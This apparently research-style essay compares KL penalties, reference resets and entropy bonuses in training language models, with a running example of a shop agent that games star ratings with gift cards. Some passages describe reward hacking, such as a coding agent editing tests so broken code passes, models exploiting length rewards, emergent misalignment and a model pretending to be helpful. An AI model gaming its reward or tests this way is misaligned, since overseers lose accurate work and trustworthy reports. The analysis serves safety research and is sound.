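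An anchor of sorts returns at the end of their recipe. Training on one skill after another had eroded earlier skills, so in the last stage earlier versions of the model act as teachers. Each token earns

log [π_teacher/π],

and the average of this over the model's own answers is the KL divergence from the teacher with its sign reversed. The last stage is therefore a KL penalty with no other reward. But the teachers are themselves products of the earlier training, and the developers picked them for their skills. If an earlier stage taught a teacher to exploit its reward, this stage would pass the exploit on.

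*Tmax* (2026) is a recipe for training agents to work in a terminal. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 33% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Lambert, who worked on *Tmax*, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omitted the penalty.

Other teams found that they needed the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes varying the strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on writing database queries, reports that entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps without the penalty. The researchers then set the coefficient β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy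 fell more slowly, and accuracy kept rising well past the point where it had levelled off before.

Developers on both sides mostly cite speed and stability. They mention reward hacking less often, and when it occurs they tend to change the reward. The visual-spatial team saw their model earn a good score with an empty reasoning section. They added a reward for length, and the model added more empty sections. A penalty for departing from the base model, with a coefficient of 0.0001, would hardly discourage that. If the base model wrote such an answer once in a million times, the penalty for always writing it would be 0.0014 points.

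### Resetting the reference model

A third option is the reference reset, which keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which the KL term came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that this typically happens after a few hundred steps. The researchers who did the long runs reset the reference model now and then. They kept the penalty because it preserved entropy, stabilized learning and reduced overfitting to spurious reward signals.

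Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* why resets can speed up learning. In basic policy-gradient training, an answer's score changes in proportion to how common the answer already is. A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one and crowd it out, even while average reward rises. They construct a case in which the base model needs at most six tries on average to find the best answer, yet training needs exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward.

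A KL penalty to the base model doesn't fix this. The penalty must be weak for the policy to reach the maximum reward, but a weak penalty doesn't counteract the decline of the best answer until that answer is extremely rare. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round because each round needs only a little progress. Huang and colleagues proved that several such methods, including simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, reach nearly the maximum reward efficiently. They consider the squared-loss methods used to train earlier Kimi models to do the same thing implicitly.

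These proofs concern the maximum of whatever reward the developer supplies, which is the developer's goal if the reward is correct. The kettle shop uses star ratings as its reward, and the gift-card offer maximizes them.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how much resets weaken the original anchor. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for eight rounds at β = 0.375. In theory, this should have reduced the effective coefficient to an eighth of that, or 0.047. They estimated values about three times as high from the model's behaviour, 0.14 and 0.16 on their two tasks. The original anchor therefore weakened, but more slowly than the theory implies.

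Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets only amount to a smaller β. They left the reference model alone and shrank β instead, using β/i in round i. This did better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They attribute this to a reset holding the model near the good region it has just found, which a shrinking penalty towards the original model doesn't do.

### Limits on each update

Even recipes with no reference model usually limit how far the policy can move in one update. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these limits from penalties that pull the policy towards a baseline policy and from those that pull it towards a uniform policy, which are entropy bonuses. All three can use KL divergence, so "KL regularization" in a paper may refer to any of them.

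GRPO's penalty originally measured departure from a fixed model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained from scratch and had no such model, so it measured departure from the copy of the policy that had generated the latest batch of answers. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse, and errors increased during training. The penalty kept the policy close to the data it was learning from, whether or not the policy was any good.

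The gap between the latest copy and the policy in training has become a serious problem for agents. One program generates the answers while another updates the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Lambert reports that in the Tmax work, instability appeared when tasks ran past ten turns but not when they ran under five. GLM-5's developers discard a token from the update if the two programs' probabilities for it differ by more than a factor of two. They also clip each update, using the same limits as DAPO.

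None of this bounds the total distance. Suppose each update takes the kettle agent to the best policy under a strong KL penalty (β = 20), measured from the policy just before the update.

| Updates | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the staff (nats) | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.04% |
| 50 | 0.0008 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 70 | 0.0016 | 4.3 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 8.7 | 95% |

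No update moves the policy by more than 0.002 nats, so someone monitoring only update size would see nothing wrong. With the same β and a fixed anchor, the agent would take the exploit 0.01% of the time, however long it trained.

Training on a model's own answers seems to favour nearby solutions. Lambert cites research which found that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the starting model. He also shows a healthy run with no KL penalty, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated. But this is only a tendency, and it didn't prevent the 2.8B Pythia model from failing.

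### Safe reference models and harmful generalization

Some of the best evidence for anchors comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples without a proxy reward. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might want to prevent this without inspecting every example.

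Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four harmful datasets, with and without a KL penalty towards the original, safe model. The table shows the percentages of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Similar questions, no penalty | Similar questions, KL penalty |
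|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 52 | 26 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 23 | 9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 52 | 36 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 17 | 7 |

The penalty removed over 90% of the misalignment on general questions, but between 31% and 62% of the harm that the examples taught directly. This makes sense because the data doesn't reward the model for harmful answers to general questions, and even a mild penalty can be enough to prevent them.

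The penalty also hindered harmless changes. On made-up arithmetic problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning got 30–38% right, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty got 0–1%. On questions in Faroese, a language that the model hardly knew, the score was slightly higher with the penalty (45%) than without it (42%). In a test with GRPO on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%. So how much the penalty hurts performance depends on whether the new task contradicts what the base model already does or only adds to it.

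Kaczér and colleagues got better results overall by mixing in carefully chosen safe examples equal to 5% of the training data. This reduced general misalignment by 94% on average and didn't stop the model from learning the swapped symbols. However, 11–15% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 1–2% under the KL penalty. They also cite Soligo and others, who found that a little further training without the KL penalty brings the misalignment back. Most of Kaczér and colleagues' figures come from single runs.

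Other papers change where or when the penalty applies. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures divergence from the safe model on separate safety examples, which leaves the model freer to change on the customer's task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty, which weakens during training, to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits along with the task.

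Some of this protection may be possible without a safe reference model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early avoids much of the harm. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Small steps were also effective in the Pythia runs. But they work only while the model stays near a good starting point, and nothing pulls it back if it moves away.

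### Natural sentences and harmful plans

Some people doubt that a KL penalty restrains what a model is trying to do. They think it stops the model from writing gibberish but not from cheating in fluent prose.

The sizes of the penalties support this at the coefficients developers use. Suppose a coding agent can edit the tests so that its broken program passes, and the base model does this once in 1,000 attempts. If the agent always does it but otherwise writes as the base model would, its KL divergence from the base model rises by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Writing 200 tokens of gibberish, at 5 nats each, adds 1,000 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 1 point of reward for the gibberish and 0.007 for the cheating, so the agent will cheat if passing the tests earns 1 point.

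In principle, the penalty does cover plans, because the divergence of a whole answer counts every choice in it, including the choice to cheat. With β at about 0.43, the best policy would edit the tests only 1% of the time, but that β is far above the 0.01 to 0.1 that Slocum and colleagues give as the usual range for DPO and training with reward models. The emergent misalignment results also count against the strong version of this view, since the KL penalty there changed whether the model gave harmful advice, not just how it worded its answers.

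A β that large would also limit correct solutions. If the base model finds a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, and that solution also earns one point, the trained model would still produce it only about 1% of the time.

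## Why are the two so often confused?

Entropy bonuses and anchors share most of their mathematics, and researchers describe them with many of the same words. Some of these words have different meanings in reinforcement learning and in writing about AI safety.

### Two meanings of "soft"

In reinforcement learning, "soft" refers to a smoothed maximum. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a formula for the soft value of a situation. For a list of actions, it is

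V = log Σ exp(Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-run value of action a. The kettle agent's proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 4 give a soft value of 4.17, slightly above the ordinary maximum of 4. Smoothing helps training because a small change in the estimated values makes only a small change in the policy. A hard maximizer can switch actions completely when one estimate edges past another.

The two are often confused because their terminology overlaps. AI safety writers also call mild optimization "soft optimization", but the agent with a soft value of 4.17 offers gift cards 84% of the time, so it is soft only in the sense that its value includes an entropy bonus. The same writers have suggested the name "regularized optimization" for mild optimization, while engineers call adding an entropy bonus "entropy regularization".

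A soft method can even be more reckless than a hard one. Levine treats the choice of an action as a problem of inference: supposing that the agent did well, which action did it probably take? If luck affects the result, this supposition makes good luck look likely. The value of an action then becomes

Q = r + log E[exp(V)],

where r is the immediate reward and V is the soft value of whatever situation follows. Suppose an action has no immediate reward, a 1% chance of leading to a situation worth 0, and a 99% chance of leading to one worth −20. On average the result is worth −19.8, but the formula gives −4.6, so the agent prefers this gamble to a certain −5. Levine warns about this and gives a corrected method, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning.

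### The uniform prior

To set up the inference, Levine gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), with rewards of zero or below. For a single decision, Bayes' rule gives

π(a) proportional to p(a) exp(r(a)),

where p(a) is the prior, the probability of the action before anyone considers its reward. This is the anchored policy at a temperature of 1, with p as the base policy. But Levine makes p uniform for simplicity, which turns it into the solution for an entropy bonus. He adds that this involves no loss of generality, because a designer can put any other prior into the reward. The 2026 survey also uses a uniform prior.

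*Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) keeps the prior in the formula. A uniform prior then leads to an entropy bonus, while a bell-shaped prior leads to a penalty on control effort if the policy has the same spread as the prior.

Levine's algebra is correct, since adding β log π0(a) to the reward along with an entropy bonus reproduces a KL penalty, but the two match at only one temperature. Suppose a programmer builds the kettle staff's habits into the reward at a temperature of 2, and a colleague later raises the temperature to make the agent more cautious. The table shows how often the agent takes the exploit.

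| Where the staff's habits appear | Temperature 2 | Temperature 10 | Very high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the base policy | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| In the reward | 0.04% | 11% | 33% |

The colleague has made the exploit over 200 times as likely, because the higher temperature weakens everything in the reward, including the part that came from the staff. Someone who replaced the reward with a better one could also delete the staff's habits without knowing they were there.

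The prior is harder to overlook in research on bounded rationality, where Ortega and colleagues define a decision problem by its possible outcomes, their utilities, an inverse temperature and a prior policy. But *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains that a uniform prior reduces this kind of model to the logit function, a standard model of choice in economics. People who learn the logit version first may not realize that it contains a prior.

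### Temperature as a measure of effort

The temperature controls how hard an agent optimizes, and *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) treats it this way. But the temperature doesn't determine what the agent does when it stops optimizing.

Papers differ in how they interpret the limit where an agent can't depart from its prior policy. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) describes such an agent as irrational and "entropy-dominated". In the kettle shop, that agent would do what the staff do, with an entropy of 0.33 nats out of a possible 1.10. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) uses the same limit for chance events, such as the roll of a die, where the base distribution isn't anyone's behaviour.

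The symbols add to the confusion. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) uses α for the weight on entropy, so a large α makes the agent more random. In the 2012 paper, α is the inverse temperature, so a large α makes the agent a maximizer. Similarly, a large β means perfect rationality in the 2018 paper on bounded rational agents, but in language-model training it usually means staying close to the base model.

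### Quantilizers without a base policy

Popular accounts often describe a quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from its best few options instead of always taking the best one. They may mention only at the end that the options should come from what people would do. Without that detail, a quantilizer sounds like an entropy bonus with a cut-off, and the randomness seems to be what makes it safe.

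This description raises the reasonable worry that a very capable AI might fill its list of options with thousands of versions of one dangerous plan, so that a random choice would probably pick one of them. Similarly, a child who earns points for trying new foods might argue that a trivial change makes an old food new.

As the example of the eight gift cards showed, the worry is justified if the quantilizer weights every item on a list equally, but not if the options are samples from a fixed model of human behaviour.

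### One penalty with several jobs

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for their KL penalty, and later writers have added more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as a way to keep the trained model close to the style of the reference model, which is usually a model already trained to follow instructions. Each purpose requires something different from the reference policy.

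| Purpose of the penalty | What the reference policy needs |
|---|---|
| Varied answers | Variety |
| Exploration | Some chance of trying actions that might turn out well |
| Keeping the reward model accurate | Outputs like those that the reward model learned from |
| Keeping a style | That style |
| Preventing harm | A low rate of harm |

With a short list of actions, a uniform policy can serve the first two purposes, but it rarely serves the others. Someone who knows the KL penalty mainly as a source of variety might therefore replace it with an entropy bonus and expect to lose nothing.

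Taricco warns that an entropy bonus and a KL constraint to a reference policy have different meanings and failure modes. But he groups two kinds of KL constraint under the heading of relative entropy. One measures departure from the policy before the latest update, and the other from the policy that produced a fixed dataset. The first slows changes to the agent's policy without keeping it near any fixed policy, as the kettle agent's many small updates showed.

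For some purposes, the KL penalty may not be needed. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, cites experiments by Gao and others that compared the penalty with stopping training early. At the same divergence from the base model, the penalty gave a higher proxy reward but no higher true reward.

### Is closeness to the base model a stopgap or the purpose?

Researchers who agree on the formula for the KL penalty still disagree about its purpose. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning a language model. They treat the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence, and they say training should approximate the updated distribution.

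Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the optimal result of training is a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. In one experiment, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris". It learned to mention Paris as often as possible, although further mentions earned nothing. Better exploration wouldn't fix this lack of variety, because even with a perfect reward, the optimal policy writes a single text if one text scores highest.

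The Bayesian reading is exact when β is 1 and the reward is the log of the probability that a text has some desired property. Suppose the base model gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time. A judge estimates that A has a 50% chance of being polite and B a 95% chance. The weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the updated model gives A 68% of the time and B 32%.

At β = 0.1, the model would give B 99% of the time, as if ten independent judges had supplied the same evidence. Developers who use coefficients of 0.1 or less are therefore treating the reward as much stronger evidence than a single judgment. Hubinger and colleagues recommend basing rewards on the log of a probability where possible, because that makes it clearer what the model is updating on.

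#### The case for a stopgap

Critics of the Bayesian view think developers should work out what they want and optimize for that. The best action usually isn't random, so a well-trained model should often end up with zero entropy. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a model that sometimes suggests a longer one.

If users want ten different answers, developers can reward variety directly, for example by scoring each answer on how useful it would be if the earlier ones had failed. Keeping a model close to web text is a roundabout way to get that variety. Critics may still use a KL penalty to keep a model exploring, or to slow its changes so that people can keep the reward model up to date.

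#### The case for closeness

Defenders of anchoring doubt that the reward will ever be good enough, because people may never be able to judge reliably whether a model is telling the truth about a complicated subject. Keeping the model close to existing text limits how far it can exploit people's mistakes, and the reward model then only has to be accurate on similar text.

Hubinger and colleagues hope to use models that predict what people would write under given conditions, and they worry that reward training might turn such a predictor into an agent with goals. In theory, a KL penalty prevents this by making the trained model a conditioned version of the original.

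Reward training often causes mode collapse, where a model settles on one successful kind of answer. Hubinger and colleagues, who don't value variety for its own sake, suggest that this might even be desirable for safety, because a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes write things that no human would. So they favour anchoring to a trusted base policy, but see a possible danger in the randomness that an entropy bonus encourages.

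#### What the disagreement turns on

The critics' point about zero entropy is a good objection to rewarding randomness, but it doesn't weaken the case for an anchor. A kettle agent that always does the ordinary job has zero entropy, yet it diverges from the staff's habits by only 0.11 nats. The uniform policy has the highest possible entropy and diverges by 2.77 nats.

Whether to keep the anchor depends mostly on the reward. If the shop could measure true utility and use it as the reward, the highest-scoring agent would also do the best job, and an anchor would only hold it back. If the reward is star ratings, an agent trained without the anchor ends up giving everyone gift cards.

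The Bayesian argument justifies the form of the penalty but not the choice of prior. Web text contains plenty of lies and insults, so a model that stays close to it isn't necessarily following a trusted policy. The reward can also select the wrong part of the prior. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training for helpfulness could produce a model of a helpful AI or of one pretending to be helpful, since both would score well.

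The argument for preserving a whole distribution is strongest when people want a model of what humans know and write. It is weaker for an agent that searches the web or runs software, because the agent has to choose good actions. But such an agent can also do more harm, which strengthens the separate argument for anchoring it to a trusted policy.

### Low entropy and rigid habits

Research on entropy collapse has also led to the claim that low entropy is itself a sign of poor alignment. One version compares a collapsed model to a psychotherapy patient with a rigid habit, such as a man who agrees to everything his friends suggest, or a teacher who answers every question confidently, even when she doesn't know the answer. The habit once brought approval, so the person stopped trying alternatives and is slow to find out when one would work better. A model trained by reward loses rare actions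 in the same way.

A well-adapted policy can have zero entropy. A teacher who spoke with confidence exactly when it was appropriate would be completely predictable in each situation, but nobody would call her rigid. Similarly, a man who always agrees to go to a bar unless the friend who asks has a drinking problem has a policy with zero entropy, just as he would if he agreed every time. His policy is better than always agreeing because it takes more of the situation into account, which entropy doesn't measure.

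Learning doesn't strictly require randomness either. An agent that tracks several hypotheses can choose the action it expects to learn the most from, and needs randomness only to break ties. Common reinforcement learning methods don't track hypotheses like this, so they rely on random trials.

The comparison with psychotherapy helps explain why a collapsed model is slow to learn, but flexibility doesn't make a model's goals any better. If customers began giving five stars in return for gift cards, an agent that still occasionally offered them would discover the exploit sooner than one that never did.

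### A short test for any proposal

These confusions are easier to avoid with three questions:

1. What does the policy become at infinite temperature?
2. Why should anyone trust that policy?
3. Over which set is the policy random?

For a method without a temperature, the first question concerns its weakest setting, such as q = 1 for a quantilizer.

| Proposal | Policy at infinite temperature or weakest setting | Reason to trust it | What it randomizes over |
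|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Uniform choice | None, unless nearly all the actions are safe | The programmer's list of actions |
| KL penalty to the staff's habits | The staff's habits | Years of records | Actions that the staff sometimes take |
| The staff's habits folded into the reward | Uniform choice | None, unless nearly all the actions are safe | The programmer's list of actions |
| Quantilizer over short computer programs | Uniform choice of program | None | All short programs |
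| KL penalty with reference resets | The latest reference model | Only as good as the reward that trained it | Texts that the latest model might write |

The third question also covers what counts as one choice, such as a single step or a whole chat, and whether the options differ in ways that matter.

A proposal with good answers to all three questions can still be unsafe at the temperature developers use, as with the anchored kettle agent at β = 0.2.
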